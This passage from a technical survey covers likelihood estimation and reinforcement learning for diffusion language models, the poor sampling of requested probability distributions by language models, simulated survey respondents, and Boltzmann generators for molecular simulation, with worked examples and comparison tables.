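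Diffusion models look better under the exact scores than under the lower bound. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token, so lower is better. On text from Wikipedia, the perplexity of the 8-billion-parameter model LLaDA fell from 15.29 to 14.50, compared with 7.94 for Llama 3, an autoregressive model of the same size. In a separate set of smaller models, the exact scores implied that diffusion needed about 9 times as much training compute to match autoregressive models, rather than about 16 times. LLaDA's accuracy also rose, by up to 9.7 points, on all six multiple-choice tests where Turok and colleagues used likelihoods to pick the answer.

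These figures seem to conflict with *LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which calls the bound's bias negligible for a well-trained model. But they don't measure how loose the bound is for random orders. The bound assumes a random order, while Turok and colleagues score the distribution produced by a confidence rule, so some of the improvement could come from the better order.

### Why reinforcement learning needs probabilities

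Reinforcement learning changes a model so that its samples earn a higher average reward, Σ p(y) R(y). The gradient of p(y) is p(y) times the gradient of log p(y), so the gradient of the average reward is

Σ p(y) × R(y) × ∇ log p(y)

This is the policy gradient. We can estimate it by sampling answers, checking them, and raising the log probability of each in proportion to its reward. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward to get its advantage. If one of four answers is correct, it gets an advantage of 0.75 and the others get −0.25, so training makes the incorrect answers less probable.

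Generating answers is slow, so GRPO uses each batch for several updates. After the first update, the answers come from an outdated version of the model. GRPO corrects for this with importance weights, the ratios of the new probabilities to the old ones, and limits how much a ratio far from 1 can affect the update.

A lower bound is a reasonable substitute for the log probability of a good answer, because the true value can never be below it. But Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPG* that lowering the bound for a bad answer need not lower its true probability. Suppose the answer in the two-chain example were wrong, and training cut its probability after the second chain from 0.001 to 0.000001. The probability implied by the bound would fall from 0.03 to 0.001, but the model would still give the wrong answer 45 percent of the time.

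The ratio is the exponential of a difference in logs, so it magnifies noise in that difference. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, found raw ratios of whole answers unusable because the difference grows with length. A change of 0.1 per token over 256 tokens gives a ratio of e^25.6, or about 130 billion. They divide the difference by the number of tokens, which reduces the ratio in this example to e^0.1, or about 1.11. This stabilizes training, but the result is no longer the correct importance weight.

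If the model fills in confident positions first, even a perfect estimate of the bound would apply to a different sampler from the one that generated the text. Tang and colleagues argue that the ratios then cannot correct for outdated samples, and cite work in which such mismatches caused training to collapse.

### Estimators for diffusion language models

*d1* (Zhao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first policy-gradient method for masked diffusion models. The method scores an answer by blanking out all of it, running the network once, and multiplying the separate token probabilities, as in the 0.005 estimate for "New York". LLaDA had averaged 128 random maskings per score, which Zhao and colleagues considered too much computation to repeat throughout training. Their method also blanks out random parts of the question, so that each update uses a slightly different estimate and the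 same answers can be used for more updates.

The one-pass estimate ignores all the words available to the model while it was writing. UniGRPO, a later method, splits the lower bound into one contribution per token. These contributions add up to a valid bound, but none of them is the probability of a token. Ou and colleagues compared both approaches on Sudoku with training on the bound for the whole answer, and only the whole-answer bound gave stable learning. Training with the one-pass estimate made little progress, and training with per-token contributions improved at first and then collapsed.

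Zhu and colleagues focused on noise in the scores. They trained LLaDA on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, using a loss that compares the trained model's log probabilities with those of a fixed reference model. Because this loss is nonlinear, that noise also biases it. Using eight random maskings per answer instead of one cut the variance of the estimated comparison from 44.0 to 1.0 and raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 80.1 to 83.3 percent. This took about eight times as much computation, but still less than 0.5 percent of the amount used for pretraining.

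The method also used the same maskings for both models, so much of the noise cancelled. Without this, the variance with four maskings rose from 2.2 to 2,184. Yet GSM8K accuracy fell only from 82.8 to 82.0 percent, and the score on one chat benchmark improved, so variance is a poor predictor of the final result.

Wang and colleagues raise a lower bound for good answers and reduce an upper bound for bad ones. The upper bound takes the log after averaging over maskings. They leave out a constant that doesn't affect the gradient, so the formula can guide training but doesn't give a usable probability. In practice, they use an equal mix of the two bounds for bad answers. This mix reached 90.0 percent on Sudoku, compared with 82.4 percent when they used the lower bound for all answers and 68.8 percent when they ignored bad answers.

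The choice of maskings also affected accuracy. LLaDA writes in blocks of 32 tokens, so Wang and colleagues kept the earlier blocks visible, hid the later ones, and masked tokens at random only within one block. On Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, this raised accuracy from 62.8 to 69.9 percent, while replacing the lower bound with the mixture gained only 2.8 points.

Tang and colleagues avoid probability ratios. They hide some of the tokens in a sampled answer and train the network to move the log probability of those tokens toward its old value plus a multiple of the answer's advantage. A correct target would also subtract a normalizing constant, but leaving it out worked well in most tests.

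They also collected results for LLaDA from several papers and their own runs. These are percentages of problems solved, averaged over answer lengths of 128, 256 and 512 tokens:

| Method | Substitute for the answer's probability | Sudoku | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA before this training | None | 15.7 | 18.7 | 75.9 | 37.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | One pass with the answer blank | 22.2 | 33.9 | 78.0 | 37.7 |
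| UniGRPO | Lower bound, split by token | Not reported | 48.2 | 80.0 | 36.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | Lower and upper bounds | 82.4 | 69.9 | 84.2 | 38.4 |
| Ou and colleagues | Lower bound for the whole answer | 86.0 | 81.0 | 82.4 | 39.5 |
| Tang and colleagues | None; adjusts predictions directly | 89.4 | 83.1 | 85.4 | 40.6 |

Better estimators improved results by a large amount on the two puzzles and modestly on mathematics. Scores on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose by less than four points in total. Evaluation settings vary between papers, so differences of a point or two mean little.

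### When checking the answer is enough

The sum over orders is unnecessary if training only has to reward sampled texts. Each sample comes with a record of how the model wrote it, and we can score this path instead. Raajesh, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models*, start from the identity

Σ p(text) R(text) = Σ p(path) R(text at the end of the path)

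The policy gradient can therefore use log p(path), the sum of the log-probabilities of the steps the sampler took. A program checks the final text, and training does not require the text's total probability.

Reasoning models already train this way on problems with checkable answers. The program samples a chain of thought and an answer, checks the answer, and raises or lowers the probability of the whole sequence.

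A diffusion model's path includes the positions it chooses as well as the tokens. Some earlier path-based training ignored the positions, and Raajesh and colleagues construct a case in which this misses a change that would increase the reward. The usual confidence rule for choosing positions also has no useful gradient, because a small change in the network either leaves the order the same or changes it abruptly. Raajesh and colleagues replace the rule with a random choice that favors positions where the model is more confident. With answers of 512 tokens, models trained with their method solved 87.1 percent of GSM8K problems, versus 84.8 percent with a path-based method that scored only the tokens.

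Scoring a full path takes one pass per step, or 128 in their training runs. To save computation, they group the steps into 32 segments and evaluate 12 of them, which makes the gradient approximate in practice, although it is exact in theory. Kunde, Doudi and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages*, also train on individual steps without scoring the whole text, and use the entropy of the predictions to choose the steps.

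### Training on the likelihood of a reference answer

Some questions have a known answer but no reliable program for checking other answers against it. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) describes a method for these questions that samples only the chain of thought, appends the reference answer, and uses that answer's probability as the reward. In the two-chain example, the rewards are 0.9 and 0.001, and their average is 0.45, the true probability of the answer. The method therefore avoids the bias that comes from taking logarithms.

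A checker that accepted only the reference answer would give the same average reward, but with more noise. After the first chain, it would give 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise, while the likelihood method always gives 0.9. The gradient also has a second term, which directly raises the probability of the reference answer after chains that already make it likely.

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) aims to increase log p(y) instead. The gradient of log p(y) is the gradient of p(y) divided by p(y), and estimating it as a ratio of two sampled averages gives a biased result. The method therefore maximizes a lower bound on log p(y), the average of log p(y | z).

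Maximizing the bound, rather than the true probability, puts much more weight on raising the answer's probability after chains that make it nearly impossible. Suppose an update increases the answer's probability after the bad chain from 0.001 to 0.01. The true probability rises only from 0.4505 to 0.455, but the value implied by the bound roughly triples, from 0.03 to 0.095. This emphasis could help with hard questions, where every chain gives the answer a tiny probability and the plain likelihood reward is close to zero.

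*Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) builds on the more general bound, in which q can depend on the answer. Chains written with access to the answer are more likely to lead to it, but the model might never write them without that access. The factor p(z)/q(z) inside the logarithm penalizes such chains.

Each of these likelihoods is for one particular wording of the answer. Suppose that after a good reasoning chain the model writes "1/2" 60 percent of the time and "0.5" 30 percent of the time. If the reference answer is "0.5", the likelihood reward is 0.3, although the model is right 90 percent of the time.

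## Coin flips by language models: distributions stated correctly and sampled badly

A language model can also write a probability as part of its text. If we describe a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time and ask for the chance of heads, the model writes "70 percent". But if we ask it to flip the coin once in each of 1,000 separate conversations, it might answer "heads" 980 times. *Do LLMs Play Dice?* (2024) was an early report that models identified probability distributions well but sampled from them poorly.

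The example involves three quantities that are easy to confuse:

| Quantity | How to measure it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated odds | Ask for the probability and read the reply | 70 percent |
| Next-token probability | Read the network's output for "heads" just before it answers | 0.98 |
| Answer frequency | Count the answers over many separate calls | 980 of 1,000 |

A model's next-token probabilities and the frequencies of its answers agree if the model answers immediately and the program samples from its unaltered probabilities. Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) checked this on a small Llama model in *UnpredictaBench*. The model's answers followed its next-token probabilities closely, so the sampling step works, but both were far from the requested distribution. The stated odds are text about the coin, and nothing in a language model's design makes them match the probability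 of the token "heads".

If the model reasons first, the next-token probability at the end of one chain of thought is weak evidence of how often the model gives each answer across repeated runs, because the chain may already have determined the answer.

The mismatch also affects ordinary advice. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3.3 70B statistics on burnout, anxiety and depression among hospital staff. In a multiple-choice question about the chance of anxiety, the model assigned 99.96 percent probability to the correct answer, 11 percent. In an open-ended conversation based on the same statistics, it named anxiety as the most common condition, then calculated a higher rate for burnout (14.6 percent) than for anxiety (10.5 percent).

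### A test with 101 coins

*Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4.1 nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B on 101 imaginary coins, with the probability of a 1 ranging from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. For each coin, the study made 100 separate calls and compared the frequency of 1s with the requested probability.

Each model was off by an average of 20 or 21 percentage points across all the coins and four wordings of the request. A program that always flipped a fair coin, whatever the request, would be off by 25 points on average. A perfect sampler would be off by about 3, because 100 flips is a small sample.

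Llama's error was 25 points when the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, and 12 points with the best wording that gave both probabilities. But the best wording differed between models. Asking for longer reasoning, up to 500 words, had no consistent effect.

Llama was much better at judging flips than at producing them. When given 100 flips from an ordinary random-number generator and asked whether they came from a coin with a particular bias, it usually rejected the wrong biases. Its judgments were much less accurate on flips it had produced itself, largely because those flips contained too many 1s.

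### Accepting and rejecting proposed flips

Speculative decoding refines rejection sampling, which turns samples from a distribution q into samples from a target distribution p. Ordinary rejection sampling accepts a sample x with probability p(x)/(M q(x)), where M is the largest value of p(x)/q(x), and otherwise discards it and draws again.

Suppose we want a coin that gives 1 with probability 0.2, and we have only a fair coin. The ratio p/q is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for a 1 and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for a 0, so M, the larger ratio, is 1.6. We accept every 0 and a quarter of the 1s. From 1,000 fair flips, we keep about 500 zeros and 125 ones, so the fraction of ones is 125/625 = 0.2. Like importance weighting, the method needs the ratio of the two probabilities, but the samples it keeps all count equally.

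Xiao and colleagues carry out this procedure with a natural-language prompt. The prompt describes the target coin and a fair coin, gives the result of one flip of the fair coin, and asks the model to explain its reasoning and then write T to accept the flip or F to reject it. A program supplies the proposed flips and collects the accepted ones.

With this method, called verbalized rejection sampling, Llama's average error fell from 20 points to 6. The error fell by more than half for most combinations of model and wording.

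This is surprising, because deciding whether to accept a flip is itself a biased coin flip. The researchers' explanation is that the model's bias affects fewer of the results. In the example, the model should accept every 0, and models are reliable when the correct acceptance probability is 1. Suppose the model accepts 35 percent of the 1s instead of 25 percent. The program then keeps 175 ones and 500 zeros, so the frequency of 1s is 0.26, an error of 6 percentage points. The same 10-point bias in direct sampling would produce a 10-point error.

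More generally, they prove that rejection sampling has the smaller error if the model's bias is below

1/(Q × M) − 1

where Q is the frequency, among the proposals, of the outcome that the model should sometimes reject. For this coin the limit is 1/(0.5 × 1.6) − 1 = 0.25, or 25 points. The proof assumes that the model is equally biased in both tasks. Llama's direct flips were mostly within the limit, so Xiao and colleagues credit the algorithm with most of the improvement.

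The prompt's wording also affected the error. In one experiment, the researchers always proposed a 1 and adjusted the target coin to vary the correct acceptance probability. Even without random proposals, the error was 12 points, well below the 20 for direct sampling. Llama's explanations often left out M, so better arithmetic wasn't the reason. When the prompt told it to include M, the error rose to 18 points. With random proposals, the same instruction raised the error only from 6 points to 7.

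Much of the randomness in the full method therefore comes from outside the model. If the target is a fair coin, M is 1 and the model should accept every proposal, so the program makes all the flips.

### Newer models

*Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) found a more extreme pattern in eight models. When told to return 1 with probability 0.45, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 1 in only 2 of 100 calls. Even at 0.49 the answer was nearly always 0, and above 0.5 it was nearly always 1. A model that always picks the more likely answer is off by 25 percentage points on average, the same as one that ignores the requested probability. Raising the temperature to its maximum, which makes token choices more random, had almost no effect.

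The models behaved the same way when they had to work out the odds themselves. In one problem, an RNA fragment matched two genes equally well, and earlier fragments had matched gene A 1,000 times and gene B 1,500 times. All five models tested concluded that they should answer A 40 percent of the time but then almost always answered B.

Yang and Zhang suspect that training on questions with one correct answer encourages models to always choose the most likely answer, since that is the best policy on an exam. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found evidence that training after pretraining contributes. They asked models for a random digit from 0 to 9 and read the next-token probabilities. The reasoning version of OLMo 3 7B gave the digit 3 a probability of 69 percent. The base version, which had been trained only to predict text, gave every digit between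 6 and 14 percent.

Tests from 2026 cover many more distributions. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on sampling from 15 standard distributions. With 1,000 separate calls per distribution, ten models failed a statistical test on all 15, and the eleventh passed on one. Abaskohi and colleagues used 448 tasks and a more lenient test on 100 answers. The best model, Nemotron 3 Super, passed 33 percent of the tasks, GPT-5.4 passed 15 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 5 percent. Letting four models reason before answering raised their scores by at most 3.5 points.

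*Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (Żatuchin, 2026) describes requesting 200 six-number lottery tickets from each of six systems in September 2026. GPT-5.6 Luna produced only eight different tickets, and one of them made up half of its answers. Across the six systems, the most common ticket's share ranged from 23 percent for Grok 4.5 to 68 percent for Perplexity's Sonar. If the tickets were random, the chance of any repeat among 200 would be about 1 in 700. Żatuchin did not rule out that some providers reused stored answers.

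Asking for many samples in one response helps somewhat, because the model can compensate for its earlier answers. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the median model passed 7 percent of the distributions when sampling this way, and the best passed 40 percent. But compensating also makes the samples too regular. When Yang and Zhang asked for ten flips with a 15 percent chance of a 1, most models usually gave exactly one 1. Independent flips would give three or more 1s about 18 percent of the time.

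An opponent can exploit predictable choices. Gu and colleagues had Gemini models choose one of four servers to inspect, with instructions to pick each equally often. If the choices had been truly random, an attacker would succeed 75 percent of the time. The models chose some servers so rarely that an attacker who had watched them would succeed at least 96 percent of the time.

### Random numbers from outside

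Capable models can sample correctly if the prompt includes a random number. Gu and colleagues gave Qwen3 32B the number 0.639 and a list of seven colors. The model multiplied 0.639 by 7 to get 4.47, rounded down to 4 and, counting from zero, picked the fifth color, purple. Over many such calls, Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters passed tests for uniform digits and a normal distribution. These models can convert a random number into a sample, but they lack a good source of random numbers.

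Models that can run code can call a random-number generator, but this failed at first in Gu and colleagues' tests. Each call started a fresh copy of Python, apparently with the same seed (starting value), so the result was the same every time. Telling the models to set the seed from the clock solved the problem for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 did not always follow the instruction. Gu and colleagues suggest using a generator that keeps its state between calls.

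One method that needs no tools has the model write its own random text. These strings are biased too. Kimi K2.5, for example, used only 29 of the 95 available characters. Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, therefore ask the model for two strings and compare them position by position. The result is 1 if the first string's character comes later in the standard character order, and 0 otherwise. If both strings have the same bias and are independent, either character is equally likely to come later. Ties count as 0, so if 6 percent of the pairs are ties, a 1 appears 47 percent of the time. The method came closer to the target distribution than both direct sampling and a single-string method in 24 of 25 combinations of model and distribution. Its weakness is that the two strings may not be independent,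 because the same model writes both in one response.

### Simulated survey respondents

Researchers and companies use language models as stand-ins for people, for instance to test a questionnaire before paying for interviews. They can ask the model to answer many times, each time as one person, or ask it directly to estimate the percentage of people who would give each answer.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared the approaches on political opinions, values and taste in books. They measured error as the share of respondents who would have to change their answers to match the model's distribution. GPT-4's error was 23 percent for stated percentages, 28 percent for a list of 30 simulated answers and 55 percent for next-token probabilities. Assuming that every answer was equally popular gave an error of 36 percent.

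In newer models, stated percentages still differ from next-token probabilities. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, asked three open models to answer as people from particular countries. On 37 percent of the questions, the answer with the highest stated percentage was not the one with the highest next-token probability. The next-token probabilities were far too concentrated on one or two answers, while the stated percentages were slightly too even.

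Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) report in *Emulate or Estimate?* that base models are better at playing individual respondents than their chat-trained versions. They had models answer 59 economic questions from a Pew survey in free text and sorted the replies into the survey's categories. The error was 25 to 27 percent for three base models and 37 to 46 percent for their chat-trained versions. Giving every category an equal share would have produced an error of 27 percent, so the base models were barely better than that by this measure, although their wrong answers tended to be close to the right ones. The chat-trained models roughly doubled the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans, while the base models shrank them to about 70 percent of their real size. Claude Opus 4.6, which estimated the percentages instead of playing respondents, had an error of 14 percent.

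These errors can distort a simulation even if each answer sounds plausible. Suppose 55 percent of a town's commuters would drive and 45 percent would take the bus. A model that always picks the more likely option would have everyone drive, so the simulation would overstate traffic. Zhao and colleagues found similar distortions when they asked for descriptions of 1,000 people with specified demographics. GPT-4o included no Hispanic people, although the prompt asked for 20 percent, and the heights varied by 3 centimeters instead of 10.

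For multiple-choice answers, a simple remedy is to have the model state the percentages and use a random-number generator to draw the respondents' answers. This is harder for conversations or free text, where nobody can list all the possible outputs with their percentages. Any errors in the stated percentages also carry over into the simulation.

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, measured how large those errors are by asking how many randomly chosen people would give an equally accurate estimate. Across 250 questions from polls conducted after the models' training, sixteen models were as accurate as random samples of between 7 and 49 people. For a question with a 60–40 split, a sample of 49 people has a typical error of 7 points. Simulating a panel of sixteen personas was not consistently more accurate than asking for the percentages directly.

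Drawing 10,000 respondents from the model's percentages would give a standard error of only half a point, but that figure doesn't include how far the percentages are from real people's answers. Asking a second model is not a reliable check on that error. On an older set of questions, when the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93 percent of the time.

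## Molecular simulation: correcting samples with their likelihoods

The true distribution of a molecule's arrangements is known from physics up to a constant, unlike that of people's answers to a survey. At temperature T, a molecule takes on an arrangement x of its atoms with probability proportional to exp(−E(x)/kT), where E(x) is the energy of the arrangement and k is Boltzmann's constant. Chemists have formulas for E, called force fields, that score any arrangement quickly. They want averages over this Boltzmann distribution, such as the fraction of time a protein spends folded.

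The standard way to get these averages is molecular dynamics, which simulates the motion of the atoms in steps of about a femtosecond (10^−15 seconds). Olsson, Noé and colleagues note in *Looking Under the Streetlight* (2026) that the slow changes of shape that matter in experiments take between a microsecond and a second. Simulating one such change therefore takes between 10^9 and 10^15 steps. The changes are slow because the molecule has to cross energy barriers like those that trap MCMC chains.

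In 2019 Frank Noé and colleagues introduced the Boltzmann generator, which replaces most of the waiting with a learned sampler:

1. Run a simulation that may be too short to visit each shape in the right proportion, and train a model on the arrangements it produces.
2. Draw independent samples from the model.
3. Compute the energy E(x) of each sample and its density q(x) under the model.
4. Give each sample the weight exp(−E(x)/kT)/q(x), and take weighted averages.

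This is self-normalized importance sampling, so the unknown constant Z cancels. It requires a model that can both produce samples and compute their densities.

### The density of a continuous flow

Invertible flows meet this requirement, but only with restricted networks. Many Boltzmann generators instead use a continuous flow, which starts from noise and follows dx/dt = v(x, t) for one unit of time. Almost any network can supply the velocity field v. We can treat a diffusion model as a continuous flow too, because its score function determines a velocity field.

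The density still depends on how much the flow stretches space, but the stretching now happens gradually. If the velocity increases along some coordinate, the front of a tiny box of points moves faster than the back, so the box gets longer. Its volume grows at a relative rate equal to the sum of these slopes over all d coordinates, and the log density falls at that rate:

d log p(x)/dt = −(∂v₁/∂x₁ + ∂v₂/∂x₂ + … + ∂v_d/∂x_d)

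For example, the one-dimensional velocity v = 0.7x roughly doubles all distances in one unit of time. The log density falls by 0.7, so the density halves.

Computing all d slopes takes about d network evaluations at every time step, where d is three times the number of atoms. Rehman, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *FALCON*, used 257 steps for alanine dipeptide, a standard test molecule with 22 atoms, so the density of a single sample takes about 257 × 66, or 17,000, evaluations. For hexa-alanine, which has 63 atoms, 207 steps take about 39,000. Sampling without densities needs only one evaluation per step, and often fewer steps.

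Hutchinson's trace estimator is an alternative that needs less computation. The slopes are the diagonal entries of the Jacobian matrix J, and their sum is its trace. The estimator draws a random vector ε, for instance with entries of +1 and −1, and computes ε·(Jε), which takes roughly as much computation as one or two evaluations. Suppose J has 1 and 2 on its diagonal and 3 in the other two places. The vector (1, 1) gives 1 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 9, and (1, −1) gives 1 + 2 − 3 − 3 = −3. The average is 3, the correct trace, but each estimate is off by 6.

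This noise enters the exponent of the weight. If the log density has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise alone cuts the effective sample size to e^(−1), or 37 percent, of its value without noise. A standard deviation of 2 cuts it to e^(−4), or 2 percent. OuYang and colleagues point out that keeping the precision constant may require computation that grows with the square of the number of coordinates. Rehman and colleagues found they needed the exact trace to keep the weights stable.

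Weighting good samples with inaccurate densities can make them worse. Tan, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Equilibrium Sampling with Sequential Boltzmann Generators*, trained a continuous flow on two of the larger peptides (short chains of amino acids). The energies of its raw samples overlapped well with those from simulation, but the weighted samples matched the simulation poorly. Tan and colleagues attribute the mismatch to errors in the computed densities.

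### Densities in a few steps

A flow map replaces hundreds of small steps with a few large jumps. The network predicts the average velocity over an interval of time, and the sampler moves the point by that velocity times the interval's length. The density equation doesn't work with such large steps. *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* (Ai, He and colleagues, 2025) tested this on small photographs. An ordinary flow with 1,024 steps gave 3.12 bits per color value. A flow map called MeanFlow produced good images in one step, but its computed likelihood was −98 bits per color value, which is impossible because a compressor can't use a negative number of bits.

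FALCON, the method of Rehman and colleagues, applies the change-of-variables formula to each jump. This requires the full Jacobian, which takes about d network evaluations, and its determinant, which takes about d³ operations. OuYang and colleagues emphasize the d³ term, while Rehman and colleagues call it negligible. For hexa-alanine, where d is 189, the determinant takes about 7 million operations, which is little compared with 189 evaluations of a network with 3.2 million parameters. The main burden is the Jacobian, which takes so much memory that OuYang and colleagues could run FALCON on only 100 hexa-alanine samples at a time, compared with 10,000 for their own method.

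The formula also assumes that each jump is invertible. If two noise points land on the same arrangement, the formula counts only one of them, so the density is too low and the weight too high. FALCON's training therefore penalizes the network if a jump forward and a jump back don't return to the starting point. A weak penalty left the jumps poorly invertible, and a strong one made the samples worse. With the chosen penalty strength, a second network learned to reverse the jumps with an error of about 10^(−4), similar to that of ordinary flows. This is good evidence that the jumps are invertible, but Rehman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't efficiently guarantee that the densities are correct.

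F2D2, a method by Ai and colleagues, avoids Jacobians when sampling. Its network has a second output that predicts the change in log density over a jump. One version is trained to make the change over a long jump equal the sum of the changes over its two halves. For very short jumps, the training target is the divergence (the sum of the slopes), which F2D2 gets from the noisy trace estimator.

SCALLOP, introduced by OuYang and colleagues, removes the trace estimator from training too. Each training point is a mixture x = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁ of known noise x₀ and a known data point x₁. The second output learns to predict

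[d − x₀·(v(x) − (x₁ − x₀))] / (1 − t)

where v comes from a flow that has already been through training. Many combinations of noise and data pass through the same x, and each gives a different target. If v is exactly right, however, their average is the rate at which the log density changes. The formula contains no derivatives of the network. In practice, the network predicts a separate value for each coordinate and adds them up. OuYang and colleagues report that the variance during training was up to 100 times lower than with F2D2.

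### Results on small peptides

Tan and colleagues went back to an exactly invertible flow, the transformer-based TarFlow, and added a correction after sampling. Their sequential Boltzmann generator moves the samples with Langevin dynamics while the target changes gradually from the flow's distribution to the Boltzmann distribution. At stage τ, between 0 and 1, the energy is

(1 − τ) × (−log q(x)) + τ × E(x)/kT

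and each sample's log weight changes at the rate −E(x)/kT − log q(x). If the samples stayed still, the total change would be the log of the ordinary weight. Because they move toward more typical arrangements, the final weights vary less. Each step needs the gradient of log q, which is cheap for TarFlow but would require differentiating through the whole solver for a continuous flow.

OuYang and colleagues compared the methods on four peptides. The table gives the effective sample size as a percentage of the number of samples. FALCON-A is FALCON trained with a different loss. The sequential generator's figures are for ordinary weights, without the Langevin correction.

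| Molecule | Atoms | Jumps per sample (all but the sequential generator) | Sequential generator | FALCON | FALCON-A | F2D2 | SCALLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alanine dipeptide | 22 | 4 | 3.0 | 6.7 | 9.7 | 6.6 | 8.8 |
| Tri-alanine | 33 | 8 | 5.2 | 7.7 | 10.4 | 7.9 | 8.8 |
| Alanine tetrapeptide | 42 | 8 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| Hexa-alanine | 63 | 16 | 3.4 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 3.3 | 4.2 |

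The first three methods' figures come from Rehman and colleagues, who used 10,000 samples, and the others are from 200,000.

At 3.4 percent, 10,000 weighted samples give about the same precision as 340 perfect ones. That is enough to estimate the frequency of a common shape with a true probability of 0.1, where the standard error is about √(0.1 × 0.9/340) = 0.016, compared with 0.003 for 10,000 perfect samples. For a shape with probability 0.001, the standard error is about 0.0017, which is larger than the probability itself. Matching the precision of 10,000 perfect samples would take about 294,000 samples from the model, provided that the weights are accurate and the samples cover all the important shapes.

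A low effective sample size matters less when samples take little compute to generate. On alanine dipeptide, a continuous flow with FALCON's architecture reached an effective sample size of 26.4 percent with 257 steps, while FALCON reached 6.7 percent with 4, so FALCON produced about 16 times as many effective samples per step. OuYang and colleagues report that SCALLOP generates samples and their densities about 10 times as fast as the sequential generator's flow and 100 times as fast as FALCON, which more than makes up for its lower effective sample size on hexa-alanine.

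However, SCALLOP's weighted samples were less accurate in some respects. For hexa-alanine, the distance between their energy distribution and the simulation's was 5.8, compared with 0.9 for FALCON, although SCALLOP reproduced the angles that describe the molecule's overall shape slightly better. OuYang and colleagues note that small clashes between atoms can cause large energy errors, and suggest removing the clashes with a local relaxation that takes little computation. But relaxing the samples changes their distribution, so the weights would no longer be exactly right.

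These molecules are also very small. Tan and colleagues extended their method to chignolin, a chain of ten amino acids with 138 atoms. Ordinary weighting gave an energy distance of 12.0, and the sequential correction reduced it to 3.6. *Scalable Boltzmann Generators for equilibrium sampling of large-scale materials* (2025) describes systems with thousands of atoms as still too large for existing Boltzmann generators, and develops a version for large crystals.

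### When the density is only learned

F2D2 and SCALLOP predict the log density with a network, so it contains some error φ(x). The weights are then too small by a factor of e^φ(x), and with more and more samples the weighted average approaches an average under

exp(−E(x)/kT) × exp(−φ(x))

instead of the Boltzmann distribution. An error that is the same everywhere cancels. But suppose that shapes A and B are equally probable, and the learned log density is too high by 0.5 for A and correct for B. The estimate for A tends to e^(−0.5)/(e^(−0.5) + 1) = 0.38 instead of 0.5. More samples don't help, and the effective sample size, which uses the same wrong weights, doesn't reveal the error.

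An analysis in OuYang and colleagues' appendix points to a further difficulty. If the flow that supplies v is imperfect, even a perfectly trained density output doesn't give the density of the flow's samples. It gives the density of the training data's distribution. Suppose A has a true probability of 0.9, makes up half of the training data, and makes up 60 percent of the samples. The correct weights are 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 for A and 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 for B, which give 0.9. Weights based on the training data are 1.8 and 0.2, and give

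(0.6 × 1.8)/(0.6 × 1.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.93

The weights correct the bias in the data but not the sampler's own error. OuYang and colleagues prove bounds on the resulting errors, but not on the additional error from compressing the flow into a few jumps.

Matching the average likelihood is much easier than getting each weight right. On 64-by-64-pixel photographs of faces, four-step SCALLOP and a 1,024-step flow both gave an average of 1.75 bits per color value, but their results for individual images differed by an average of 0.12 bits per color value. Over 12,288 color values, the difference adds up to about 1,500 bits, which would change a weight by a factor of 2^1,500. Peptides have far fewer coordinates, so weighting is still feasible for them. If the jumps are invertible, computing the Jacobian determinants for a small subset of the samples would check the weights.

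### States the model never visits

Weighting can't restore a shape that is missing from the samples. The training data come from the start of a simulation, which may not have visited every shape. Rehman and colleagues report that their training set for tri-alanine lacks one of the molecule's stable states.

A flow usually gives every arrangement some positive density, so in theory the weighted average is correct with enough samples. But suppose shape B has a true probability of 0.2 and the model produces it only once in a million samples. In 99 out of 100 runs of 10,000 samples, B never appears, so its estimated probability is 0 even though the effective sample size is close to 100 percent.

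In the remaining runs, B usually appears once, with a weight of 0.2/0.000001 = 200,000. The other samples have weights of about 0.8 each, or 8,000 in total. The estimate for B jumps to 200,000/208,000 = 0.96, and the effective sample size falls to about 1. A run therefore looks perfect if it misses B and looks like a failure if it finds it.

Clipping the largest weights, a common safeguard, makes this worse. It keeps a few samples from dominating an average, but here it would remove the only evidence of B. OuYang and colleagues clip weights, as earlier studies did, with a threshold of 0.2 percent, or 20 out of 10,000 samples. Tan and colleagues also consider discarding samples with very high energies before the Langevin correction, and prove that this adds its own bias. The Langevin correction is unlikely to find B if a high barrier separates it from the other shapes.

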